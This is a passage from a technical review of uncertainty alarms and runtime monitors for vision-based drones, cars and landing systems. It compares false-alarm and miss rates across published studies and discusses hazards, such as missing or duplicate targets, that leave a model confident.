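Conformal guarantees require exchangeable data, meaning that the calibration scenes and the new scene are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. Luo and colleagues point out that the new scenes do not have to be independent of one another, as long as each is exchangeable with the calibration data. The bound then holds for each scene, but misses can cluster. A single driver may never notice the clustering, but the operator of a large fleet could face many failures at once.

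A change in the mix of hazards is enough to break the condition. In the earlier example with 900 empty views and 100 two-gate views, the pooled miss rate was 15%. On a course where the two are equally common, the same threshold would miss 41%. A designer can prevent this by calibrating a threshold for each hazard subset and using the lowest, since the type of hazard is not known in advance. But a threshold that misses only 5% of those two-gate views would flag 74% of the ordinary scenes, so solving the problem would require a better score.

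The guaranteed miss rate does not cover kinds of hazard that are missing from the calibration set. Suppose a designer calibrates the alarm on empty views and pairs of real gates, and the drone then meets the reflection of a gate in a window. The ranking argument does not apply to such reflections, and their scores could always be lower than every calibration score. The alarm would then miss all of them, even though its guaranteed miss rate is 5%. Adding more empty views and pairs of gates to the calibration set would not help.

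Feldman and colleagues derive their bound from uninterrupted flights, so it covers a flight only up to the first alarm. If the drone then turns to search for a gate and resumes its course, its camera may capture views that did not appear in the calibration flights.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure how far a guarantee carries over to a new environment. They first estimate ranges for the vision system's error probabilities in the original environment and calculate the lowest probability of safe operation within those ranges. They then use data from the new environment to estimate the probability that the error probabilities there fall within the same ranges. This lets them state, for example, 90% confidence that the system operates safely at least 95% of the time. The method can reveal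 that a guarantee no longer applies, but it needs data from the new environment first, so it comes too late for the first encounter with an unforeseen hazard.

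## False alarms and missed failures in driving, landing and drone studies

Larger studies of driving, landing and drone flight produced false alarm and miss rates, which the gate experiment did not. Most of the hazards in these studies were bad weather, faulty networks, misplaced runway boxes and nearby obstacles, so the rates apply only indirectly to scenes with missing or multiple targets. A small test with a physical robot is closest to those scenes, because the robot encountered covered lane markings, forks and intersections.

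### Simulated driving

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles on a network that turns images from a car's front camera into a steering angle. Like the gate drone's control networks, it learned by imitation. They trained it on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving in a simulator, then looked for warnings before 265 failures, in which the car left the road. The failures came from three sets of simulations:

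- **Extreme conditions:** 21 laps with rain, snow, fog or changes between day and night, some of them combined.
- **Moderate weather:** 30 laps, ten each with rain, fog and snow.
- **Faulty networks:** sunny laps driven by networks with deliberate faults, such as inadequate training.

The uncertainty score was the spread of the predicted steering angles. Grewal and colleagues kept the highest score in each time window and fitted a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive quantities) to the scores from sunny laps. They set the alarm threshold, τ, at a high percentile of that curve. If τ is the 99.9th percentile, 1 sunny window in 1,000 should raise a false alarm.

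They looked for warnings one, two and three seconds before each failure. The car drove at 30 miles per hour, so it covered about 40 metres in three seconds. Earlier work with the same simulator had found that three seconds was long enough to prevent a failure.

The table gives precision and recall averaged over the three sets and three warning times, along with precision in extreme conditions alone.

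| Method | Precision | Recall | Precision in extreme conditions | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 22% | 13.6 ms |
| 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 42% | 2.5 ms |
| 10 networks | 79% | 96% | 42% | under 5 ms |
| 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 100% | 17.7 ms |

Dropout detected nearly as many failures as the ensembles, but almost two-thirds of its alarms were false. More runs did not help. With 128 runs, precision was 36% and recall 88%.

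Warnings were less reliable the further ahead they came. The ten-network ensemble detected every failure one second ahead but only 88% of failures three seconds ahead. In moderate weather, it detected 79% of failures three seconds ahead, compared with 63% for dropout.

These results are somewhat optimistic because Grewal and colleagues report each method at the percentile that worked best for it on the test failures. This matters more for dropout, which got worse at the higher percentiles, than for the ensembles, which did well at all of them.

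The running times are for a desktop processor with 16 threads. The ensembles were fast because their networks were small, about 4.7 megabytes each, and ran at the same time.

### "Without any false alarms"

The driving study's abstract says that deep ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", even with relatively few networks. This is true for the faulty networks, where the ensembles of five and ten had 100% precision at every warning time. In moderate weather, both had 100% precision at one and two seconds, but at three seconds precision fell to 72% for the ensemble of five and 89% for the ensemble of ten. In extreme conditions, 58% of alarms from each of these ensembles were false. The ensemble of fifty had no false alarms in extreme conditions, but its precision in moderate weather also fell to 72% at three seconds.

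It is unclear which driving produced the false alarms. Grewal and colleagues write that they counted false alarms on normal sunny laps when describing their method, but that they measured precision in abnormal conditions when presenting their results. They use the abnormal conditions to explain why precision was lower than the threshold should have given.

The second account fits the numbers better. A precision of 42% means about 1.4 false alarms for each detected failure. If only 1 in 1,000 sunny windows raised a false alarm, it would take about 1,400 windows of sunny driving per detected failure to produce that many, but each set had only one sunny simulation for comparison. Either the fitted threshold gave far more false alarms than intended, or many false alarms came from bad-weather driving that did not end in a failure.

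A false alarm is a less serious mistake when the car happens to get through heavy snow than when the road is clear. The study does not report the number of false alarms per hour for either condition.

The simulations varied the weather and the quality of the network, but not the number of roads ahead. Thick fog can hide the road, which resembles a missing target, but Grewal and colleagues do not report such cases separately. The faulty networks were tested only on ordinary sunny images, and their results are encouraging because they show that uncertainty can rise before a failure even when nothing about the image is unusual.

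### The same recordings with a different count

Results can differ greatly between recordings from the same source. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) also tested a ten-network ensemble on the moderate weather and faulty network simulations, plus one recording with changes between day and night. The ensemble detected 26% of 65 failures in bad conditions and 22% of 180 failures by faulty networks, with no false alarms. Grewal and colleagues' ten-network ensemble had an average recall of 92% in moderate weather and 95% for faulty networks.

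The threshold, τ, explains part of the difference. Ayerdi and colleagues set it at 1.1 times the highest score in normal driving, which avoids false alarms but misses more failures. Lowering τ would not have been enough, because the area under their ROC curve for faulty networks was 0.42, so normal driving usually scored higher than driving that ended in a failure.

This is probably because they compared stretches of very different lengths. They counted each stretch once, according to whether its score ever crossed τ, and a longer stretch has more chances to cross it. The normal stretches appear to have been about 1,650 images long, while a stretch before a failure could be as short as 100. Grewal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing windows of equal length.

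*Centaur* (2025) reports another driving result, which lies between these extremes. Its best uncertainty score detected 62.8% of the frames on which the planner would fail in navtest, a benchmark for driving planners.

### Covered lines and forks on a physical track

Ayerdi and colleagues ran their main test on a small four-wheeled robot that follows a road marked with coloured tape on a laboratory floor. It drives at up to 0.4 metres per second, and a neural network steers it from camera images taken ten times a second. The robot completed 30 laps of each of two test circuits without leaving the road.

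The researchers then changed the surroundings so that the robot left the road, and made nine recordings on each circuit. In one, they covered both lines of the road, which removed the robot's target. Another had a fork and a third had an intersection, both of which gave the robot more than one road to follow. The other six each had one of these conditions: one covered line, darkness, a flashlight on a straight, a flashlight on a curve, an obstacle on a straight, or an obstacle on a curve.

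A ten-network ensemble detected one of the nine failures on each circuit. Monte Carlo dropout with 16 runs detected none. The ensemble raised false alarms on 2 of 30 normal laps on one circuit and 1 of 35 on the other, so it flagged more normal laps than failures.

Ayerdi and colleagues do not break these results down by type of change. Six of the 18 recordings had a missing target or several possible ones, and the totals imply that dropout missed all six and the ensemble at least four. This is the most direct evidence here from a physical vehicle, and it is discouraging, but there is very little of it. Dropout's six misses in six attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate of up to 39%.

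The strict threshold and the unequal lengths of the recordings affect this test too. The failure recordings averaged about 140 images, against about 360 for a normal lap of the first circuit and 240 for the second. On the first circuit, the area under the ROC curve for dropout was 0.02, so almost every normal lap had a higher peak score than almost every failure. Sharp bends on a long lap could cause these peaks. A fairer test would compare each changed scene with the same few metres of track before the change.

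Ayerdi and colleagues propose a different alarm, which flips each image from left to right and runs the network again. The steering angle should reverse, so the score is how far the new angle is from the exact opposite of the original. The alarm detected four of the nine failures on the first circuit and five on the second, and raised three false alarms on normal laps of the second.

However, it also flagged two and four of nine laps with milder versions of the same changes, which the robot completed safely. It was better at detecting changed surroundings than at telling harmful changes from harmless ones, for which its area under the ROC curve was 0.54 on one circuit and 0.55 on the other, close to chance.

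The flip test might work on the gate drone's empty views. A drone that turns right by default would also turn right on the flipped image, which would give a high score even if all of its networks agreed. But the drone trained only on clockwise flights, so it might also get a high score on clear views.

Neither the ensemble nor dropout could have kept up with the camera on the robot's own computer, which ran the networks without a graphics processor. At ten images a second, the software has 0.1 seconds for each image. The ensemble took slightly longer than that, and dropout took 0.175 seconds. Ayerdi and colleagues computed all the detection results afterwards from recordings.

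Good results in simulation may not carry over to a robot. In the simulator, SelfOracle, an alarm that reconstructs each camera image and flags large reconstruction errors, detected all 65 failures in bad conditions. The same version detected only about 10% of the robot's failures under corrupted images or changed surroundings.

### Runway detection with three monitors

Dario and colleagues counted errors image by image. Each of their 2,212 test images contained exactly one runway, and the detector had to draw a box around it. A box was correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. An image counted as an error if it had a missing, extra or badly placed box.

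By this count, the detector failed on 20.2% of the images. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the paper also reports that the detector found 78.1% of the runways. With one runway per image, that would mean errors on at least 21.9% of the images.

None of the three monitors tested used an uncertainty estimate. One checked whether the aircraft was inside the approach cone, and another checked image properties such as brightness. The third stored the ranges of values in the detector's last layer for correct detections in training, then rejected detections whose values fell outside those ranges.

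The table gives the results as shares of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the error rate among the images each monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors left undetected | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
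| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the correct results. They rejected about 41% of all images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The model's results on the remaining images were only slightly more reliable than its results on the full set.

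The monitor of internal values was the most selective, rejecting 20% of the errors and 8% of the correct results. The other two did little better than chance at finding errors, although that is not their only purpose. An operator may want the system to reject an aircraft position outside the approach cone even when the detector has found the runway.

The monitors' ranking reversed on corrupted images. Averaged over the 15 combinations of corruption and strength, the monitor of internal values rejected 19% of the errors and 17% of the correct results, so it could barely tell them apart. The monitor of image properties detected 82% of the errors but also rejected 71% of the correct results. It detected every error under strong noise only because it rejected every image, as it did in four other combinations. The cone check could not respond to the corruptions because they did not change the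 aircraft's recorded position.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems. They list ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and conformal prediction as further options but do not test them.

To measure mission hazards, this test would need images with no runway or two runways, and labels that record whether the aircraft could tell which runway to use. Without those labels, an alarm on two correctly detected runways would count as wrongly rejecting a correct result.

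### Uncertainty about runway corners

Other landing projects use the network's uncertainty to judge how precisely it has located points on a runway. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, add to a trained detector an output that predicts how far each runway corner may be from its estimated position, and in which direction. The system can give uncertain corners less weight or discard them. The detector's original predictions stay the same, so a developer does not have to validate them again.

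Klushyn and colleagues learn these error sizes from the training data and state that the sizes apply only to similar images. They do not try to detect unfamiliar inputs, which they regard as the purpose of dropout and ensembles. Their output could show that a corner is blurred or hidden, but it assumes the detector has found the right runway.

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wrong the aircraft's estimated position could be if one of the runway points is faulty and the system has not detected the fault. It extends the consistency check from *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, which compares the points with the known shape of the runway. The extended check produces a protection level, a bound that the position error exceeds only with a small, chosen probability.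 If the bound is larger than the error allowed for landing, the system declares itself unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments.

The calculation covers only the kinds of fault that the designer lists. Bruvik and colleagues explain that without such a list the bound would be infinite, because some faults shift the position estimate without making the points inconsistent. For example, the network could place all four corners on a parallel runway of the same size. The corners would fit the known shape perfectly and pass the consistency check, but the aircraft's estimated position would be too far to one side.

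Bruvik and colleagues demonstrate the method on an example runway. Neither they nor Klushyn and colleagues set out to measure how often an alarm goes off when the runway is absent or ambiguous.

### A drone that hesitates near obstacles

*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated drone with a forward-facing stereo camera and a program that plans a path around obstacles. It defines decision uncertainty as inconsistent commands within a short time, such as repeated changes of heading. It measures this uncertainty from the planner's control signals, not from a vision model.

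The researchers generated about 5,000 drone flights past two box-shaped obstacles. A search program moved, resized and turned one of the boxes to make the flights harder, and it favoured layouts in which repeated flights took different paths. Three of the researchers then labelled two sets of flights by hand, marking a flight as unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or within 3 metres on a path with a high risk of collision.

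| | Set of 189 flights | Set of 542 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights with uncertain decisions | 16 of 25 (64%) | 123 of 138 (89%) |
| Uncertain flights that were unsafe | 16 of 32 (50%) | 123 of 166 (74%) |
| Other flights that were unsafe | 9 of 157 (6%) | 15 of 376 (4%) |
| Detecting uncertainty: precision, recall | 90%, 84% | 96%, 93% |
| Predicting danger: precision, recall | 43%, 52% | 74%, 87% |

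Uncertain flights were about 9 times as likely to be unsafe as other flights in one set, and about 19 times as likely in the other. But 11% to 36% of the unsafe flights showed no clear hesitation beforehand. In other flights, the drone hesitated for several seconds and then found a safe path.

Khatiri and colleagues detected uncertainty automatically by training a network to reproduce five-second sections of the drone's planned heading from normal flights. The network reproduces unusual patterns badly, so its error serves as the uncertainty score. They averaged the score over four overlapping sections because ordinary turns at waypoints also caused brief peaks.

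This detected uncertainty well but predicted danger less well. In the smaller set, even an alarm that identified uncertain flights perfectly would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 64% for danger. Khatiri and colleagues suggest adding information from inside the planner.

The alarm flagged about 10% of the safe flights in both sets. Precision differed partly because the larger set contained about twice the share of unsafe flights. Unsafe flights would be much rarer in ordinary use than in tests designed to cause danger. If 1 flight in 100 were unsafe and the alarm kept its error rates from the larger set, only about 8% of the flights it flagged would be unsafe.

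Warnings came on average 50 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle in the smaller set, and 42 seconds before in the larger one. The drone was still about 3.5 metres away when the warning came. The lead time was long because the drone hovered and turned while looking for a path, which a racing drone does not do.

The effective sample is also smaller than the number of flights, because the 189 flights used only 21 obstacle layouts and the 542 flights used only 53.

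This kind of heading monitor could detect a drone that keeps switching between two gates. It would probably miss the drone of Arnez and colleagues, which averages its networks' predictions. When that drone flies straight between two gates or turns steadily to the right in an empty scene, its heading doesn't change abruptly, so the score stays low. The disagreement among the networks would be visible only before their predictions are averaged.

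### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The studies differ in what they count as a failure, a false alarm and a single case:

| Study and method | Failure | Single case | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grewal and colleagues, ten networks | Car leaves the road | Time window | 96% | 21% of alarms |
| Ayerdi and colleagues, ten networks, changed surroundings | Robot leaves the road | Recording or lap | 2 of 18 | 3 of 65 normal laps |
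| Dario and colleagues, three monitors | Missing, extra or misplaced box | Image | 48% | 39% of correct results |
| Khatiri and colleagues, heading monitor | Drone too close to an obstacle | Flight | 52% and 87% | 10% of safe flights |

An average of the detection rates would have no clear meaning because the rates cover different signals and failures: a network's disagreement one second before a car leaves the road, an aircraft's position at the moment of a misplaced box, and a drone's hesitation. The average would also depend on how many tests of each kind happened to be available.

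The false alarm figures have different denominators. The 21% for simulated driving is the share of alarms that were false, so it depends on how many failures the test contained. The other figures are the share of harmless cases that triggered an alarm, where a case can be anything from a single image to a flight of about two minutes.

Some of the false-alarm rates are easier to compare when converted to time. The heading monitor falsely flagged about one flight for every 20 minutes of safe flying. The robot's ensemble flagged one normal lap for every 11 minutes of driving. For the simulated car, the intended rate of 1 window in 1,000 would mean a false alarm about every 17 minutes with one-second windows, but the study does not show that the ensemble achieved this rate in sunny weather.

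These rates are similar, but the corresponding detection rates range from 11% to 96%. The runway results cannot be converted in the same way because the test images were not continuous video, so we cannot tell from them whether wrong rejections would come in bursts.

Only the robot test included scenes with a missing target and scenes with several targets. Ayerdi and colleagues have published their recordings, so without building a new track, other researchers could score the six relevant ones separately and compare them with equally short sections of normal driving.

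## Hazardous scenes that leave the model confident

An uncertainty alarm cannot distinguish a hazardous scene from an ordinary one if the model is equally confident in both. Lowering the threshold enough to flag the hazardous scene would also flag the ordinary one. Checks that measure something other than the spread of the model's outputs can catch some of these hazards.

### How a hazard passes without a flag

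All the networks may choose the same wrong gate, and the variance is then as low as for a clear view of one gate, as in the earlier two-gate calculation. Networks trained on the same flights also share the biases in that data, so adding more of them may not produce any disagreement.

A vision model can mistake a similar object for a missing target. Suppose the gate is out of view and the drone's camera shows a square window frame. If the perception model encodes the frame as a gate, the control networks receive an ordinary encoding and agree on a path to the window. Montoya and colleagues found a similar pattern in object detectors. The detectors were better at finding unknown objects that resembled known classes, such as foxes and zebras for a detector trained on dogs and horses, but they also most often mistook these objects for known ones.

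A detector can also miss the target. It assigns a confidence value only to each box it draws, so a missed target has none. If a detector misses one of two runways, it outputs a single high-confidence box, just as it would for a clear view of one runway.

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced why two detectors missed objects in four image collections. Miss rates ranged from 17% to 49%. In images from robots exploring underground, the detectors missed about 17% of the objects, and in 83% to 95% of those misses, the detector had located the object but classified it as background. In images of objects seen from unusual angles by a humanoid robot, the main cause was that the detectors mistook one known class for another.

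Finally, an unfamiliar image can produce familiar internal features, which is the feature collapse described earlier. Models that estimate how probable an image is have a related weakness. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, Ng and Easwaran, 2021) discusses a model that was trained on photographs of everyday objects and failed to recognise most images of house numbers as unfamiliar. The paper cites experiments suggesting that this happens because an image's complexity strongly influences its estimated probability. An empty view of floor and sky may be simpler than a view of a gate, so such a model could give it an especially high probability.

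Output uncertainty can fail to give warning across a whole task. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested failure alarms on a robot control model that succeeded in 51% of its attempts. An alarm based on the highest entropy of the model's outputs had a balanced accuracy of 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left unflagged.

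### Sixteen scores on ambiguous and unfamiliar images

Weiss and colleagues used their generated images to test 16 scores on classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing. They included ambiguous images in the training data, so the ambiguous test images were familiar to the classifiers. They then compared ordinary images with four kinds of difficult ones:

- **Ambiguous:** two labels are plausible.
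- **Corrupted:** noise or another effect degrades the image, but its label stays the same.
- **Invalid:** the image belongs to the wrong collection, such as a shoe shown to a digit classifier.
- **Manipulated:** someone has altered the image slightly to make the classifier fail.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve for eight of the scores, first for digits and then for clothing. A useless score would have an area of 0.5.

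| Score | Ambiguous | Corrupted | Invalid | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 0.97, 0.92 | 0.78, 0.72 | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| Dropout, entropy | 0.96, 0.91 | 0.80, 0.74 | 0.80, 0.79 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.87, 0.73 | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.83, 0.86 | 0.78, 0.61 |
| 20 networks, entropy | 0.97, 0.89 | 0.83, 0.77 | 0.84, 0.66 | Not tested |
| 20 networks, mutual information | 0.84, 0.57 | 0.84, 0.76 | 0.88, 0.70 | Not tested |
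| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31, 0.32 | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.98, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.86 |
| Nearest-example distance | 0.48, 0.31 | 0.87, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.85 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.62, 0.53 | 0.84, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.49 | 0.95, 0.80 |

The two distances use the network's internal activations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's activations are from the training average for the predicted class, relative to the usual spread of those activations. The nearest-example score uses the training example of the predicted class that is closest to the image. It compares that example's distance from the image with its distance from the closest training example of another class.

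Entropy was best at detecting ambiguity, even when computed from a single network. The distances were best at detecting corrupted and manipulated images of clothing, and they did well on both kinds of invalid images. But they failed on ambiguity: their areas were below 0.5, so ambiguous images usually looked more typical of the training data than ordinary ones did, possibly because the same generator produced the ambiguous training and test images, which made them very similar.

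Entropy detected every kind of difficult image better than chance, but some kinds better than others. Dropout entropy had an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 on ambiguous digits and 0.80 on invalid images. If all scores follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a threshold that allows 5% false alarms would miss 20% of the ambiguous images and 68% of the invalid ones.

Using two scores would be more balanced. If dropout entropy and Mahalanobis distance each had a threshold that allowed 2.5% false alarms, together they would raise at most 5% and miss at most 30% of the ambiguous digits and 17% of the invalid images. Weiss and colleagues likewise conclude that developers need several kinds of score to cover all four problems.

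### Ambiguous gates and unfamiliar empty views

The drone's networks predict velocities instead of class probabilities, so the closest equivalent to the successful entropy scores is the total variance. It was also the safest single score in the earlier two-gate calculation. Disagreement and feature distance are poorer choices for two-gate views that were common in training. On ambiguous clothing, the mutual information of the 20 networks had an area of only 0.57, and both feature distances had areas below 0.5.

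Training data also affect confidence. When tested on ambiguous digits, classifiers trained only on ordinary digits were more confident than those trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits, with an average entropy of 0.73 compared with 1.22, but they were right less often. Similarly, leaving two-gate views out of a drone's training data could make it more confident about them without improving its choices.

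Feature distance is a more natural choice because an empty view is unfamiliar to the drone's perception model. Reconstruction error may not work, even though the model already learns to reconstruct images. A reconstruction model that Weiss and colleagues trained on images of clothing could not distinguish digits from clothing (area under the curve 0.49). They suggest that a model trained on complex images also learns to reconstruct simple ones, and an empty view may be similarly simple.

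If the perception model and the control networks were both trained on empty views, and the training flights always turned right at those views, neither kind of score would flag an empty view, because it would be familiar and the control networks would produce similar outputs.

All these predictions come from small greyscale images with class labels, so they need testing on gates and runways.

### Distance in the model's internal features

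The drone group's results show that the choice of feature score matters. In their experiment with dirty camera lenses, Arnez and colleagues found an area under the ROC curve of 0.77 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.95 for the separate entropies of the numbers in the encoding. They suspect that the distance did badly because it assumes that the encodings follow a Gaussian distribution. To avoid overconfident results on abnormal images, they also changed dropout to switch off whole regions of an image's internal features rather than single units. Neighbouring parts of these features carry similar information, so switching off single units removes little of it.

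The group later extended this approach to object detectors. In the benchmark by Montoya and colleagues, scores based on internal features identified only about 9% of the unknown objects least like the training data, compared with about 3% for scores based on the outputs. Both kinds of score apply only to boxes the detector has drawn, so even a perfect score would miss an object without a box.

A distance measure can also flag a situation as failing when it is only new. Park and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour distance on the robot control model. Its balanced accuracy was 76% on tasks that were also in its reference data and 64% on new tasks. The balanced accuracy of Mahalanobis distance fell from 67% to 51%.

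### Predicting missed detections

When a detector misses an object, the object often still causes activity inside it. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) describes an alarm that uses this activity to catch missed traffic signs. The alarm finds regions where the activity is strong but the detector has not reported a sign, and a second classifier decides whether the detector missed one there.

Miller and colleagues suggest a similar warning for detectors that first propose regions likely to contain an object and then classify them. A region with a high proposal score but no final box may contain a missed target. In their tests, the proposal stage had located the object in every case where the classifier labeled it as background. But on everyday photographs, about 20% of one detector's misses occurred at the proposal stage, so this warning would not catch them.

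Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a small network to predict from a detector's internal features whether the detector had missed any object in an image. To make the training labels, they ran the detector on labelled images that it had not trained on and marked whether it missed anything in each one. The network combines features from four layers, because small or hidden objects may leave traces in different layers from large ones. It takes less than a millisecond per image.

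The table compares it with a predictor that uses only the detector's confidence values. The tests used two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, and two driving image datasets, KITTI and BDD100K.

| Detector and images | Area, confidence | Area, internal features | Misses not flagged, confidence | Misses not flagged, internal features | Lowest possible false alarm rate, internal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
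| DETR, KITTI | 0.85 | 0.91 | 18% | 21% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.74 | 0.84 | 31% | 20% | 12% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.80 | 0.80 | 42% | 13% | 26% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.70 | 0.72 | 17% | 3% | 54% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Suppose an ROC curve is concave, as it is for a sensible score, and passes through the point with false alarm rate f and detection rate t. The area A under it is then at least (1 + t − f)/2, so f ≥ 1 + t − 2A. In the last row, t is 0.969 and A is 0.716, so f is at least about 0.54. The predictor flags nearly every image with a missed object, but also more than half of the images without one.

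On BDD100K, the areas are almost the same for both predictors, so much of the apparent improvement in missed errors may come from a threshold that raises more flags. The gain on KITTI is clearer.

Such a predictor covers images where the detector misses a runway, but not images where no runway is in view. In the latter case, the detector is right to draw no box and the correct label is "no error", even though the system has nowhere to land.

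### Counting targets and recognising background

A direct check is to count the targets and raise a flag unless there is exactly one. This flags an empty view even if the image is familiar and the networks agree. The count also shows whether there is no target or too many.

The accuracy of the count depends on the detector. Suppose the detector misses each gate independently 17% of the time, the rate Miller and colleagues found underground, and never draws a false box. It detects only one of the gates in 28% of two-gate views, so those hazards are not flagged. It detects no gate in 17% of one-gate views, which causes false alarms. With a miss rate of 2%, the figures fall to 3.9% and 2%. A distant or half-hidden second gate would be harder to detect than these averages suggest.

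A window frame that looks like a gate raises the count to two when a real gate is also in view, which triggers an unnecessary flag. If the view is otherwise empty, the count is one and the hazard goes unflagged.

Lowering the detector's confidence threshold picks up more targets but also more background. In *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection*, Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos (2025) address this problem for drones that look for other aircraft. A single uncertainty score can be high both for an unknown object, which the drone must avoid, and for a patch of cloud, which it can ignore. They therefore trained a small network to sort each detection into known object, unknown object or background. Its inputs include the detector's confidence, the entropy and a measure of how typical the features are.

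The extra network trains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor and slows the detector only from 28 to 27 images a second. Average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, rose from 66.2 to 69.2 on clear images and from 49.6 to 58.7 on corrupted ones. A similar network could learn to treat window frames as unknown objects instead of gates. But such a network sorts only the boxes it receives, and Loukovitis and colleagues discard those with a confidence below 0.2, so it cannot recover a target the detector has missed completely.

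### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model accepts images and text and answers in text. A drone could send it a camera image with the question "How many gates are visible?" This method needs no special training on empty views, and the drone could send a follow-up question to check whether an object is a real gate or a reflection.

Published error rates for counting gates or runways in this way are hard to find. The closest measured comparison is for robot arms, where Park and colleagues' small failure detector was 13.1 percentage points more accurate than a monitor based on a vision-language model and more than 2,000 times faster. If the small detector took one millisecond, the vision-language monitor would take over two seconds, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel more than 20 metres in that time. Park and colleagues add that vision-language monitors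 tend to detect a failure only after it has fully developed.

Researchers have therefore tried these models as slow advisers. In simulated flights, *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) pairs a vision-language model with a conventional controller that finds lines and simple gates and updates its commands 30 to 50 times a second. The drone slows down while it waits for advice, and it records its position so that it can return if it passes the relevant place before the advice arrives.

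In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation*, Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026) compared three models of different sizes in a similar system. They conclude that model size limits safe use more than delay does, and stress that the model must follow a fixed command format as well as answer quickly.

For a fast drone, however, even a good answer can come too late. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that a collision may happen during the diagnosis meant to prevent it. It describes a lighter monitor that learns the normal movements of a robot and the objects it handles, and warns of a problem in less than 100 milliseconds. A vision-language model is better suited to a decision that can wait, such as which of two distant runways to approach.

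### Using a second sensor

A second sensor can reveal a hazard that leaves no trace in the image. In *Evidence of Absence*, Xu and Sankar (2026) tested this on existing recordings of cars approaching blind junctions. A 56-microphone array on a stationary car picks up engine and tyre noise. If the sound indicates an approaching vehicle but the camera shows none, the system infers that a vehicle is hidden.

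The strength of this inference depends on β, the rate at which the camera misses visible vehicles. If the sound came from either a hidden vehicle or a visible one, with equal probability, and the camera reports nothing, the probability of a hidden vehicle is 1/(1 + β). Xu and Sankar measured miss rates from 4% for clear images of vehicles straight ahead to 97% under heavy artificial noise. Across that range, the probability would fall from 96% to 51%, so an empty camera report is only weak evidence of a hidden vehicle when the miss rate is high.

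The test used 42 recordings of hidden vehicles and 41 without a hazard. The system detected 88% of the hidden vehicles, on average 1.69 seconds before they came into view, which is earlier than a camera alone could have given any warning.

The false alarm rate was 107 per hazard-free hour, or one about every 34 seconds. The 95% interval is wide, from 19 to 214, because the hazard-free recordings total only about six minutes and contain about 11 false alarms. Even at 19 an hour, there would be a false alarm about every three minutes. An earlier acoustic method detected all the hidden vehicles but raised 350 false alarms an hour. When that method had to give a sustained warning, it matched the new system's 88% detection rate with 185 false alarms an hour.

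The new system did much worse with the microphones on a moving car, detecting only 29% of hidden vehicles at the same setting. Noisy rotors would probably cause a similar problem for microphones on a drone. Xu and Sankar expect bicycles and electric cars to be difficult to detect because they are quiet.

The same reasoning applies to silent objects such as gates and runways, using any source that predicts what the camera should see. If satellite navigation and a map place a runway straight ahead and the detector finds none, the detector has missed it, something is hiding it, or the position is wrong. Each of these justifies a flag, even if the vision model is confident.

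### Detecting hazards without a list

Counts, missed-detection predictors and second sensors each address hazards that a designer has thought of. An uncertainty score or feature distance doesn't require the designer to list hazards in advance, so it might also rise when a scene contains a hazard that nobody expected.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models* (2025) provides some evidence for this advantage. It tests an alarm for driving that learns the distribution of features in the training images and flags new images whose features are rare. The alarm uses large, general-purpose vision models to extract the features and needs no examples of unfamiliar images. In a comparison with 20 other methods, alarms using these features worked better than alarms designed for particular kinds of change.

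But "rare" has no single meaning. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that even perfect knowledge of the training distribution does not settle which inputs are abnormal. The density of an input depends on how the designer describes it. If z = f(x) is another description of the same input, and f is reversible, then

p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|

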